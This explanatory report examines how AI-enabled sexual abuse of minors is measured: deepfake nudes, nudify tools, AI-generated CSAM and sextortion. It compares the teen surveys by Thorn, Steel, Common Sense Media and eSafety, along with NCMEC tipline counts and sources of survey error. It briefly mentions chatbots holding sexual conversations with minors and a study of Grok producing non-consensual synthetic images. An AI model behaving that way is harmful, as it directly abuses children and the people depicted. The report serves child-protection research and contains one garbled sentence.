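# Measuring How Common AI-Enabled Sexual Abuse of Minors and Students Is

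## What is being counted, and how a case becomes a number

AI-enabled sexual abuse of minors is the sexual abuse or exploitation of people under 18 with the help of artificial intelligence, usually generative AI, which produces new images, video, sound or text on request. Police and child-protection bodies treat it as a form of technology-facilitated child sexual exploitation and abuse. INTERPOL's *Appropriate terminology* lists AI-generated material in that category along with grooming, livestreamed abuse and the sharing of sexual images of a child. Estimates of how many young people it affects differ by orders of magnitude. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers, police forces and companies count different things under similar names. Some count an image soon after it is made, while others count a case only once it appears in official statistics.

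### Forms of abuse

The form most familiar from schools is the deepfake nude, a fake nude or sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI. WIRED's investigation of school cases, summarised in Townhall's *AI Nude Deepfakes Becoming a Dire Issue in Schools* (2026), describes the usual pattern. A boy takes an ordinary photograph of a girl from social media and puts it through a nudify tool, an app, site or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a US child-protection non-profit. The few respondents who admitted making such images gave sexual curiosity, revenge and pressure from friends as reasons.

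Adults make these images too, sometimes of children they know or have already abused. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that runs the country's main tipline for suspected child sexual exploitation, has identified some of the children. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, many of the offenders in those cases were people in the child's life with direct access to the child. Other offenders are strangers who use a fabricated image for blackmail, known as sextortion. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude and the offender fabricated one to use as a threat. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites an analysis by Thorn and NCMEC of financial sextortion reports. Among reports where the analysts could tell what tactic the offender had used, 11% involved fabricated sexual images of the child.

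All of this overlaps with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the term for sexual imagery of anyone under 18, which in many laws includes AI-generated imagery. Some AI-generated CSAM is wholly synthetic and shows no real child. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) counts such images as CSAM even when nobody can identify a victim. According to Thorn, every deepfake nude of a minor is AI-generated CSAM, but much AI-generated CSAM shows no real child and so is not a deepfake nude. A count of AI-generated CSAM files therefore cannot be used as a count of abused children.

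Some abuse involves no image. An offender may use an AI-run fake account to approach a child, or a chatbot may hold a sexual conversation with a minor. NCMEC placed more than 3,000 of its 2025 reports in a residual group that includes "chat-based exploitation".

Most attempts at measurement concern deepfake nudes, because these depict living people whom researchers can survey, unlike wholly synthetic images, and because the question is fairly easy to put to a teenager. Researchers still have to decide which act to ask about. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports prevalence separately for taking, creating, sharing and threatening to share an intimate image. If a pupil makes a fake nude and keeps it on his phone, a survey that asks only about sharing will not count his victim.

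### Minors, students and staff

Minors and students are different groups, though people often treat them as one. Some pupils in their last year of school are 18 or over, and some minors do not attend school. A boy who makes a fake nude of a 17-year-old classmate has legally made CSAM, but the same image of an 18-year-old would not be CSAM, even though the school faces the same problem. A police count of CSAM offences would leave out the 18-year-old, while a school's own log would presumably include her. Of the 24 respondents in Thorn's survey who said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else, 62% had depicted an adult and 36% a minor (they could choose both).

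Teachers are also targets. *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026) describes American students making fake images of classmates and educators. Schools Week reported in *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* that 12% of secondary teachers in a British poll by Teacher Tapp, a survey service for teachers, said pupils had targeted a member of staff. The category "deepfake incidents in schools" therefore includes some adult victims and excludes the many cases of AI abuse of minors that have no connection to a school.

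### Units

In a hypothetical case, two boys at one school make 30 images of five girls and post them on two platforms. Each platform sends a report to a tipline, and so does a parent. The case involves five victims, two perpetrators, 30 images, one incident, one school and three tipline reports. Any of these six numbers could appear in a headline as the number of "cases".

The real figures also count different things. NCMEC says it identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025 combined, received more than 400,000 AI-related tipline reports in 2025, and had its staff label more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. These counts can't be converted into one another. A tipline report is one submission, and according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, an AI-related report may contain images, other files, chats or other activity linked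 to AI.

School figures count different things. WIRED counted almost 90 affected schools in 28 countries and at least 600 affected students. The Teacher Tapp poll counted teachers, and found that 23% of secondary teachers were aware of a pupil making a sexual AI image of another pupil. That 23% is not a share of schools or pupils, since sixty teachers at one school may all know about the same boy.

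Surveys of children also mix units, usually with a warning. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) draws on household surveys of about 21,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries. Its headline totals count children, but its figures on perpetrators, platforms and disclosure count instances of abuse, so a child who suffered three forms of abuse counts once in the totals and three times in the other figures. UNICEF's *Introduction to the International Classification of Violence against Children* (2026) describes a statistical standard that could help, with categories for types of violent act and separate codes for details such as the victim's characteristics, the place and the date. A body that used those codes could report acts and victims separately from the same records.

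### Prevalence and incidence

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has had an experience, either ever or within a stated period such as the past year. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population in a stated period. If classmates make fake images of a girl in March and again in October, she counts once towards that year's prevalence and twice towards its incidence.

Whether a question says "ever" or "in the past year" can change the result substantially. Thorn asked respondents whether, as far as they knew, anyone had "ever" made deepfake nudes of them with technology. UNICEF's interviewers asked how often, in the past year, "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me" had been true, and counted every answer except "never" as a yes. In a made-up example, suppose abusers target 2% of a school's pupils in each of three years. The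 past-year figure is 2% every time, but the "ever" figure after three years could be anything from 2%, if abusers target the same pupils each year, to 6%, if they target new ones.

The population needs to be defined with the same care. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) notes that those surveys represent only children who use the internet, which leaves out many children in countries with poor connectivity. Some researchers also use "prevalence" for measures that don't describe a population of people. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of the Grok chatbot on the social network X, measures the prevalence of non-consensual synthetic images as content on a platform. That is useful for judging the platform, but it doesn't estimate how many people have been depicted.

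### From event to statistic

Between the making of an image and a printed figure lie several steps, and cases drop out at each.

First, someone makes the image. At this point the maker may be the only person who knows, and the direct evidence comes from people who admit to making it. They are few and have reason to lie.

Then the victim has to learn of it, and many may not, as UNICEF warns about its own AI question. Of the 24 self-reported creators in its survey, Thorn found that 27% had never shared the image with anyone. That is only six or seven people, too few for the percentage to mean much, but it does show that such cases exist. A survey of victims can therefore only count those who know. It can also overcount through false positives, when respondents say yes to something that did not happen to them.

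Next, the victim either tells someone or tells no one. In UNICEF's surveys, children had told nobody in 41% of cases. That figure covers seven forms of technology-facilitated abuse, including unwanted sexual images and requests for nudes, but excludes the AI question, so it is only a rough guide to how often victims of deepfake nudes tell no one.

The share of real cases that reach an official body, rather than only a friend, is called the reporting fraction. UNICEF found that children reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline (again for those seven other forms). Thorn's figures for deepfake nudes are much higher: of 82 respondents who said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 34% told a parent or trusted relative, 35% reported the person to a platform, 23% to school authorities and 21% (about 17 people) to the police. The two sets of figures differ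 in country, age range and kind of abuse, and a family may be more likely to go to the police about a fake nude circulating at a school than about an unwanted message. These results give no basis for assuming that the reporting fraction is the same from one study to the next.

Cases may also never reach schools. Wei, Yeung and Roesner (2026) interviewed teachers about fake explicit images of students. None knew of a case at their own school, though most expected the problem to grow. Their schools may have had no cases, or students may not have reported them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which drew on 52 interviews and documents from four US school districts, called the prevalence of students using nudify tools on each other "unclear".

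Even when a case is reported, someone has to record it and mark it as involving AI. A head teacher may settle the matter with two phone calls and not record it, and a police officer may file it under a general image offence with no mention of AI. Labels can also miss AI-generated material or be applied where there is none. Companies flagged just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated over three years, while NCMEC's staff labelled 158,000 in the same period. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes the opposite error. The tipline's form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked on 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. None of those reports contained AI-generated material. They concerned suspected matches to known CSAM in data for training AI models.

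Last comes publication. An agency may fold AI cases into a larger total or publish nothing, and journalists hear of only some cases.

These invented numbers illustrate the whole chain. In one year, in a region with 100,000 minors, people make deepfake nudes of 1,000 of them. Of these victims, 600 learn of it, 350 tell someone, and 60 have their cases reported to an official body, which records 30 of the cases as involving AI.

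| Step | Victims left (invented) | Evidence from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes the image | 1,000 | Surveys of people who admit making images; company data on uploads and attempts |
| The victim learns of it | 600 | Youth and household surveys about the respondent's own experience |
| The victim tells someone | 350 | Surveys of friends, classmates and teachers |
| The case reaches an official body | 60 | Reports to tiplines, helplines, schools and police |
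| Officials record it as an AI case | 30 | Police, school and tipline statistics with an AI category |
| Someone publishes it | 30 or fewer | Official releases; incident lists that journalists and volunteers compile |

True prevalence for the year is 1%. A survey in which everyone who knows says yes, and nobody else does, would put it at 0.6%. The official figure would be 30 per 100,000, or 0.03%, which is one-twentieth of the survey estimate even though nobody has made a mistake. The reporting fraction is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. An analyst would have to multiply the 30 official cases by about 33 to recover the true 1,000, and would need to know the loss at every step to choose that multiplier.

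The chain also distorts trends. Suppose that next year abusers again target 1,000 minors and victims behave as before, but the police add an AI box to their form and so mark 48 of the 60 reported cases as AI. The official count rises by 60% even though the amount of abuse has not changed.

Real cases do not always pass through the steps in this order. Classmates may see an image before the victim does. In Thorn's survey, 30% of creators said they had shared their images with peers at school. A company may also find an image by scanning its own service and report it to a tipline while the child depicted knows nothing. The tipline then has a record of a victim who could not have reported the image in a survey. Two platforms can each report the same image, so the number of reports may exceed the number of victims, even though most victims have dropped out of the sequence by the reporting step.

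## Online surveys that ask teenagers about their own experience

The simplest way to find out how many teenagers have had a deepfake nude made of them is to ask them in a survey. Surveys can pick up cases that no school, police force or tipline hears of.

Four American surveys have asked teenagers about their own experience since autumn 2024. Thorn ran the earliest and repeated its main questions a year later in *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises American families on media and technology, published *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). The fourth survey, by one academic at George Mason University, is Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026), which reported the answers of 557 teenagers in PLOS One.

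The estimated share of teenagers depicted is between 4% and 6% in three of the surveys and 36% in Steel's. In a class of 30, the lower estimates would mean one or two pupils, and Steel's would mean about eleven.

### Recruiting and weighting

All four surveys reached minors through their parents, and none of the reports describes a probability sample. Common Sense Media describes its procedure most fully. Burson, a communications firm with a research arm, ran the survey. Opt-in panel companies invited parents on their lists. Parents who agreed read a consent form and handed the phone or computer to their teenager, who read a separate form, answered screening questions and took a 12-minute survey for $5. Burson set quotas of at least 250 Black teenagers, 250 other teenagers of colour and 200 LGBTQ+ teenagers. It also included trick questions to catch people who weren't reading, and checked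 for bots.

Quotas of this sort make the raw sample unrepresentative, so the researchers weight it. In Thorn's 2025 survey of 1,003 people aged 9 to 17, 274 respondents (27%) were African American because Thorn had set out to recruit extra young people of colour. Weighting reduces their share to 16%, so each of them counts, on average, as about 0.6 of a respondent. It raises the share of white respondents from 36% to 50%, so each of them counts as about 1.4. Weighting matches the sample to the census on age, gender, race and region, but it doesn't correct for traits the census doesn't record, such as how closely a parent monitors a child's phone.

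Common Sense Media calls its survey nationally representative and gives a margin of error of plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. That is the standard margin for a random sample of 1,314 people when half of them say yes. It accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, and the survey used an opt-in panel, so the true error could be much larger. Any margin computed this way for these surveys is best read as a minimum.

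Burson also ran both of Thorn's surveys, so any bias in how it recruits could show up in all three surveys. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if three separate teams had run them.

### Thorn's victim question

Thorn ran its first survey online from 27 September to 7 October 2024. Of the 1,200 respondents, 724 were aged 13 to 17 and the rest 18 to 20. The questionnaire took about 18 minutes and also covered sextortion and sexual requests from people met online. Thorn interviewed 16 child-safety specialists beforehand and had clinicians review the final questionnaire. Before each sensitive question, respondents read that the subject might be hard to discuss, that answers were anonymous and that victims were never to blame.

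Only 31% of the teenagers had heard the term "deepfake nudes" and another 10% weren't sure, so Thorn defined it as the use of technology to produce "realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person". The survey asked, "To the best of your knowledge, has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake ..." Among those aged 13 to 17, 6% (45 teenagers) said yes, 93% said no and 1% preferred not to say. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure anywhere from about 4% to 8%.

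The question's wording matches AI-enabled sexual abuse closely, but not perfectly. "Technology" is broader than AI, so a fake made by hand in photo-editing software would count, and some respondents who admitted making such images in the same survey named ordinary image editors. "Nude" is narrower than "sexual", so a teenager whose face someone had put on a body in underwear might reasonably have said no. Respondents could answer yes or no or decline, but they couldn't say that they suspected something and weren't sure. Thorn thinks the 6% is probably too low, because some victims don't know about the images and others aren't ready to disclose them.

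Among respondents aged 18 to 20, the figure was 8%. It doesn't measure abuse in childhood, because Thorn did not limit the question to images made before the respondent turned 18. A 20-year-old woman whose ex-boyfriend made a fake image of her when she was 19 would correctly answer yes.

Thorn asked the same question, word for word, between 12 November and 1 December 2025. It surveyed 1,003 minors from opt-in panels but asked only the 657 teenagers among them about deepfakes. This time the definition gave nudify and face-swapping apps as examples, which might have helped a few teenagers remember an experience. Even so, only 4%, or roughly 26 people, said yes.

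The difference between 6% of 724 and 4% of 657 could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence of progress. A real fall would also be odd because the question asks whether a teenager has "ever" been a victim. Victims who were 13 to 16 in 2024 would still count a year later. Only the 17-year-olds had left the group, replaced by new 13-year-olds. In the 2024 survey, older teenagers were no more affected than younger ones (5% at ages 15 to 17, 7% at 13 and 14), so losing the 17-year-olds should not have lowered the average. Thorn reports both figures and doesn't claim a decline.

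In the 2025 data, 3% of minors said they had ever passed on someone else's nude without permission, down from 10% a year earlier. This question also asks about lifetime experience, so a change in behaviour can hardly explain such a large drop. It suggests instead that the mix of respondents, or their willingness to say yes, had shifted. A change in panels or in the screening of careless respondents may have lowered several answers at once, including the one about deepfakes.

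The 2025 survey also found that 59% of teenagers who reported a deepfake experience or sextortion had shared, seen or passed on a nude of a minor, compared with 25% of all teenagers. The 59% figure is based on fewer than 100 people. The same young people may run into several kinds of harm, perhaps through the same apps or acquaintances, or some respondents may say yes to most questions. The published percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

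### Seeing a sexual AI image of oneself

Common Sense Media's survey ran from 21 November to 9 December 2025, overlapping Thorn's second survey by about ten days. Burson first held 20 long interviews with teenagers to help with the questionnaire, and in February 2026 it showed the results to two focus groups. The survey was mainly about pornography and exposure to it, which affects what we can conclude about victims from its results.

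The survey's best-known figure is that 44% of teenagers had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated. The survey counted any sexual or nude image or video that someone had made or altered with AI, including those showing people "in revealing or suggestive clothing". Most of what the teenagers had seen involved nobody they knew. Among the 586 who had seen any, 76% had seen fictional characters, 71% strangers and 64% celebrities, and 79% had come across such content by accident. Teenagers may also have mistaken real photographs for fakes, or the reverse. The 44% measures exposure to this content and can't be used as the share of teenagers who are victims.

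The closest thing to a victim figure comes from the follow-up question, "Have you ever seen AI-generated sexual content featuring any of the following people?" Of the 586 teenagers who had seen any such content, 11%, or about 64, chose "Myself". That is about 5% of all 1,314 respondents, so quoting the 11% as a share of American teenagers would more than double the result.

The question differs from Thorn's in ways that weaken its apparent support for Thorn's 4% and 6%. It doesn't cover who made the image or whether the person depicted had agreed, so it would count a girl who tried out an AI tool on her own photograph, or a boy whose friend pasted his face on to a bodybuilder in swimming trunks as a joke they both enjoyed. It would also miss some cases, because the respondent has to have seen the image. A girl who had only heard that boys in her year were passing one round would have to say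 no.

It is hard to say how much of the 5% reflects self-made material. The 231 teenagers who had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had were also asked, "What did you or others create AI-generated nudes or sexual content of?" Of these, 22% picked "Myself", which is about 4% of all teenagers. But "you or others" covers pictures made by the respondent and pictures made by a classmate, so this answer doesn't show how many teenagers made the pictures of themselves. The 5% is probably best treated as a rough upper limit on the share of teenagers who have *seen* a non-consensual fake of themselves.

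In all three Burson surveys, a larger share of boys than girls reported being depicted, whereas journalists have found that the victims in schools are usually girls. Among teenagers, the figures were 7% of boys and 5% of girls in Thorn's 2024 survey, and 5% and 2% in its successor. For the Common Sense Media survey, the same conversion as before gives about 6% of boys and 3% of girls. Among 13- and 14-year-olds in the 2024 survey, the figures were 10% of boys and 4% of girls, but the 10% is only about 15 boys, and a gap that size between such small groups is close to the limit of what chance could produce. Thorn says the result for younger boys needs more research.

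I can't be that the makers mostly depict boys, at least on their own account.

Of the 24 respondents in the 2024 survey who said they had created images, 74% had depicted someone female and 25% someone male. Boys may be victims in different kinds of cases, such as blackmail by strangers or jokes among friends, or they may be more likely than girls to report something that never happened. None of the three reports gives results on who made the images, which would be the most helpful follow-up here.

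### Steel's one in three

Steel surveyed 557 English-speaking Americans aged 13 to 17 between 11 and 24 January 2025, about three months after Thorn's first survey. The respondents came from a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics, made up of children whose parents had put them forward. Steel calls the survey nationally representative in the abstract but describes a non-probability sample with quotas in the methods section. Few of the parents who saw the consent form agreed to take part. Qualtrics discarded anyone who finished in under half the median time or gave the same pattern of answers across several blocks of questions, and Steel added an attention check.

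The questionnaire covered nudification tools separately from general AI image makers that work from a text prompt or an existing picture. Steel described nudification tools to the teenagers as apps, websites or other software that "shows what individuals might look like without clothing". For each kind of software, respondents answered questions about what they had done and what others of the same age had done, with and without permission. They chose from five answers: never, once or twice, infrequently, frequently, or on a regular basis. The article prints these definitions and the scale but not the wording of each item. The printed scale begins "I have never done this", which suits questions about one's own conduct better than questions about what someone else did.

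Steel's results are much higher than Thorn's. He found that 36.3% of the teenagers (202) reported that someone had made a non-consensual image of them, and 33.2% (185) that someone had shared one. He regards these figures as lower bounds, because he did not ask about images that adults had made and because victims may not know how widely an image has spread. The sampling error on the 36.3% is about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the difference from Thorn's 6%.

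There is reason to doubt that a third of American teenagers were victims by January 2025. In the same survey, 55% of respondents said they had used a nudification tool on their own picture at least once, and 44% said they had shared the result. In Thorn's survey the previous autumn, only 13% of teenagers had ever sent anyone a sexual photo or video of themselves by any means, including by accident. A meta-analysis that Steel cites found that 14.8% of young people create such images. If both sets of figures were right, about three times as many teenagers would have shared AI nudes of themselves as had shared any sexual picture of themselves, which is impossible if the samples represent the same population. Teenagers may not think of a nudified picture as "a sexual photo of yourself", which could explain part of the gap, but surely not most of it.

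About 71% of the teenagers in Steel's survey said they took it alone and 20% said a parent was present, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Answers also did not vary significantly with age between 13 and 17. Boys reported higher rates of several activities, including making images of people their own age without permission. Steel calls the study exploratory and warns that children whose parents opted out may have different habits from those who took part. The survey's main contribution may be its questions, since it is the only one of the four surveys that distinguishes making images from sharing them, and consensual from nonconsensual activity. Its percentages need confirmation from a second survey before anyone uses them as national estimates.

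### A wider question in Australia

eSafety, the Australian government's online safety regulator, asked a broader question of a larger sample in *The online experiences of children in Australia*. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it surveyed 3,454 children aged 10 to 17, each along with a parent or carer. Two weeks later, 2,302 of the children answered further questions. eSafety describes the sample as nationally representative and publishes its methodology in a separate report.

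eSafety asked children about a list of things that people online might have done to them "on purpose". One item was "humiliating or hurtful fake photos or videos made of them and shared online", which 7% said had happened to them at some time and 3% in the past 12 months. The wording mentions neither sex nor AI, so a crude collage that a classmate posted would count. The item also covers only images that were shared, so it would miss a deepfake nude that its maker kept private.

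This survey is useful mainly because it gives both lifetime and past-year figures for the same item, which none of the American surveys does. More than half of the children who had ever had the experience had not had it in the past year. This suggests that a good part of the 7% is older and more ordinary bullying with doctored pictures. If recent AI tools had produced most of these fakes, nearly all the cases would be new and the two figures should be close. Sexual AI fakes that someone shared ought to be a fraction of the 3%, unless children did not realise that the item's description covered them.

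This result is hard to reconcile with the American ones. The Australian category covers any hurtful fake that someone shared, yet it is about as common as fake nudes alone are in the American results. The Australian sample includes children aged 10 to 12, who presumably lower the average, and the countries may differ. The American panels may also attract teenagers who are more exposed, or more willing to say yes, than teenagers in general.

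### Teenagers who admit making images

All four American surveys also included questions about making deepfake nudes. Thorn asked, "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" In 2024, 1% of those aged 13 to 17 said yes, as did 2% of the whole sample, which went up to age 20. Another 1% of those aged 13 to 17 preferred not to say, and if all of them had made such an image, the share for that age group would double.

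In Thorn's 2025 survey, 2% of teenagers, about 13 people, admitted making these images. The rates were 2% of boys and 1% of girls in 2024, and 1% of boys and 3% of girls in 2025. Girls are unlikely to have overtaken boys in a year. Each sample included only a dozen or so creators, so a handful of people can reverse the result, and neither survey is enough to establish which sex makes more of these images.

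Victims outnumbered admitted makers by about six to one in the first survey and two to one in the second. Such gaps can arise because one maker can depict several people, some makers are adults, and some teenagers will have lied. None of these surveys gives the number of people each maker depicts.

The Common Sense Media figure is higher, at 8% (11% of boys and 4% of girls), but it measures something different. The question was "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?", so a sexual drawing of a cartoon character would count. Among the 231 teenagers who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51% said it showed fictional people and 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew (they could choose more than one answer). The 63% includes content made by the respondents and by people they knew, so it isn't possible to work out how many of the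 8% had made a sexual image of a real person they knew.

Even the 8% figure is uncertain. Earlier in the same report, the 586 teenagers who had seen AI sexual content were asked how they had come across it, and only 3% chose "I made it myself". That is about 18 people, or a little over 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 105 people for the 8% figure. Some creators may have thought the earlier question was about other people's content. But the two results come from the same teenagers in the same 12-minute survey and differ by a factor of about six, which suggests that a question's placement and wording can strongly affect the answers.

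According to Steel's abstract, 55.3% of participants had "created" at least one image with a nudification tool, but the results section ties the 55% to images that teenagers made *of themselves*. It does not mean that over half of American teenagers have made a fake nude of someone else. Another figure in the study is that 35% had created naked images of adults. The breakdown for images of people their own age, with and without permission, is in a supplementary table. Steel notes that most of these acts are crimes under US federal law even when everyone involved has agreed, and he suggests exceptions for teenagers of the same age.

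### The surveys side by side

Only the two Thorn surveys use the same question, so the victim and creator columns can be compared between those two rows, but comparisons involving other rows need care.

| Survey | Population | Period | Question about being depicted | Victim share | Creator share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, Sept–Oct 2024 | US, ages 13–17 (724 of 1,200 respondents) | Ever | To the best of the respondent's knowledge, "has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you?" | 6% | 1% (of someone else) |
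| Steel, Jan 2025 | US, English-speaking, ages 13–17 (557) | Ever (any answer except "never") | Whether others had made a naked AI image of the respondent without permission; the article gives the definitions and scale, not the item | 36.3% | 55.3% (of themselves); 35% (of adults) |
| Thorn, Nov–Dec 2025 | US, ages 13–17 (657 of 1,003 respondents) | Ever | Same as Thorn 2024 | 4% | 2% (of someone else) |
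| Common Sense Media, Nov–Dec 2025 | US, ages 13–17 (1,314) | Ever | "Have you ever seen AI-generated sexual content featuring any of the following people?" Answer: "Myself" | About 5% (11% of the 586 who had seen any); consent not covered | 8% (any AI sexual content, including fictional characters) |
| eSafety, Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | Australia, ages 10–17 (3,454) | Ever and past 12 months | "humiliating or hurtful fake photos or videos made of them and shared online"; not limited to sexual or AI images | 7% ever; 3% in the past 12 months | – |

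## Why teenage surveys give answers six times apart

Thorn and Steel surveyed teenagers of the same ages in the same country, about three months apart. Yet 6% of the teenagers in Thorn's first survey and 36.3% in Steel's reported that someone had made a fake nude of them. The spread of nudify tools can't explain the difference. Both surveys covered lifetime experience, and most people who were 13 to 17 in January 2025 were still in that age range when Thorn asked again at the end of the year and found 4%. The difference must come from who answered, what the researchers asked, or how truthfully the teenagers replied.

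### Who took part

Most of the families Steel approached dropped out before any teenager saw a question. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, which came with a copy of the questions, 967 (about 11%) agreed, and 936 of their children agreed too. Of these, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17 and had to stop, and another 115 didn't finish or failed a quality check. The remaining 557 came from about 6% of the families approached.

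Differences between the families who agreed and those who refused could bias the result, but only an extreme difference would produce the whole gap. Suppose each of the 9,098 parents had one eligible child, and 6% of those children, about 546, were victims. Steel's sample contained 202 reported victims. If all 202 reports were true, the sample included 37% of the victims but only 4% of the other children. Families of victims would have had to be about nine times as likely to take part, even though many parents presumably don't know that anyone has made a fake nude of their child.

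The 264 respondents with the wrong age are more worrying. Qualtrics filled the quotas using details the panel already held, so few respondents should have been the wrong age, but more than one in four were. Some records may have been out of date, but some parents may have answered the survey themselves, and some accounts may have belonged to people with no teenage child. The check caught only those who gave a wrong age, so an adult who typed "15" would have stayed in the sample. *Aspects of Gender and Sexuality*, a Finnish study of more than 70,000 pupils in two school years, excluded 2.0% of respondents for giving an unlikely age. Few pupils in those years could really have been the wrong age, so the 2.0% mainly reflects how often teenagers joke or make mistakes when asked their age.

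Common Sense Media also reported how many respondents it lost. Of the 6,666 people who clicked into the survey, 4,232 were screened out, 136 failed attention checks, 356 didn't finish, and 213 arrived after their quota was full. That leaves 1,729 people, but the report is based on 1,314 and doesn't account for the other 415. The 4,232 may include parents with no teenager as well as families who refused, so the figure can't be compared with Steel's 264. The later losses can be roughly compared. About 20% of those who passed Common Sense Media's screening failed a check or dropped out, as did 17% of Steel's respondents of the right age. By that measure Steel's survey looks ordinary, apart from its respondents of the wrong age.

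### What a margin of error means for an opt-in panel

Common Sense Media's reported margin of error, 2.7 points, comes from the formula 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who say yes (here 50%) and n is the number of respondents. If p is 5%, the margin is 1.2 points. The formula assumes random sampling and doesn't account for differences between families who join survey panels and families who don't.

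Steel and Common Sense Media both call their samples nationally representative. For an opt-in panel, this can only mean that the sample resembles the population on a few traits, and Steel's doesn't resemble it closely even on those. He describes no weighting, and 26% of his respondents lived in the South, compared with 39% of Common Sense Media's after weighting to the census. Only 17% were Hispanic, compared with 27% in Thorn's weighted 2025 sample. Correcting the ethnic mix would probably change his results little, because he found no significant differences by race.

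Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a test of how wrong such a sample can be. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew put the same question, in the same format, to 5,140 adults from a panel that it recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Among those under 30, 3% agreed. The opt-in figure was nearly seven times as high, about the same as the gap between Steel and Thorn. A margin of error would not have accounted for this difference.

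Thorn's samples also came from opt-in panels, so this can't settle which of the two surveys is wrong. Both could be too high.

### Wording and the answer scale

Several differences in wording should have made Steel's figure lower. He asked only about naked images. Common Sense Media's definition also included revealing clothing, yet only about 5% of its teenagers had seen such content showing themselves. Steel also asked only about AI tools and what other 13- to 17-year-olds had done, whereas Thorn asked about "technology", a broader term, and about "anyone".

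One difference would push the results in the opposite direction. Thorn's definition required a "realistic-looking" image, while Steel's covered any software that shows what people "might look like without clothing", which would include a crude joke app.

The layout of Steel's questionnaire may have mattered more than the definitions. The questionnaire placed questions about images that teenagers had made with permission next to similar questions about images made without it. More than half of the respondents said they had used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves. A boy who had done that, or had let a friend do it, could easily have ticked yes under the wrong question. The answer options made this more likely because they all described the respondent's own conduct. A boy who had nudified his own photo might agree with "I have done this", and Steel's count would then include him as a victim.

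Four of the five options also count as "ever". Someone clicking at random would be counted as a victim four times out of five, compared with one time in three on Thorn's three-option question. Random clicking alone is unlikely to explain the yes answers, though, because it would spread them evenly from "once or twice" to "on a regular basis", and Steel reports that most use looked exploratory rather than habitual.

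Surveys on the same subject can get different answers depending on the order of their questions and what else they ask. Thorn found less sexual extortion in its 2025 survey than in an earlier one, and suggests that question order may be part of the reason. Thorn asked about deepfakes in a survey about many online experiences, while Steel's whole questionnaire was about sexual AI images. That focus may have helped victims remember a case, or it may have made such images seem common.

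### A parent in the room

Steel asked parents to give their children privacy, but 20% of the teenagers said a parent was present. This probably made some of them less willing to admit to making naked pictures of themselves. If so, Steel's 36.3% is too low, and the parents' presence can't explain why it is so much higher than Thorn's figure.

Puzzlingly, having a parent present seems to have made no significant difference to the answers. The test is weak because only about 110 teenagers had a parent with them. Even at the usual 5% significance level, it could have missed a gap of less than about ten percentage points, and Steel used a stricter one. Some parents may also have been in the room without being able to see the screen. But one would also expect no difference if many of the answers weren't sincere, or if an adult was giving them.

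### False positives

Some people join survey panels to collect the rewards. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* describes respondents who race through as many surveys as they can without trying to answer truthfully. They tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions on any topic, and they often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want those groups. In a 2023 comparison with known benchmarks, Pew found that the average error for young and Hispanic respondents was nearly twice that for the whole population. The American survey firm SSRS warns in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* that bots can create many panel accounts and take hundreds of surveys a day.

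Pew measured how common false answers were by asking about something almost nobody has done. In a 2022 opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of respondents who called themselves Hispanic said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero.

These results concern adults. Surveys of minors go through parents, which makes cheating harder, but a cheat could pose as both parent and child.

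Real teenagers also give false answers for fun. Education Week (2014) reported that Robinson-Cimpian, who studies what he calls "mischievous responders", drew on another researcher's work to estimate that about 12% of teenage respondents may be lying. The share who are joking is smaller, since teenagers also lie for other reasons. Teenagers who give one joke answer tend to give others. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, a guide to protecting survey data, describes respondents who falsely said they were adopted or had an artificial limb and who also gave extreme answers about their behaviour. After researchers removed such respondents from a large American study of adolescents, they concluded that several published differences between groups were "substantially overstated", and journals retracted some of the papers.

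Removing pupils who fail checks for invalid answers seems to improve survey data. In *Effects of Validity Screening Items on Adolescent Survey Data*, pupils who passed the checks described their schools in ways that agreed better with their teachers' views.

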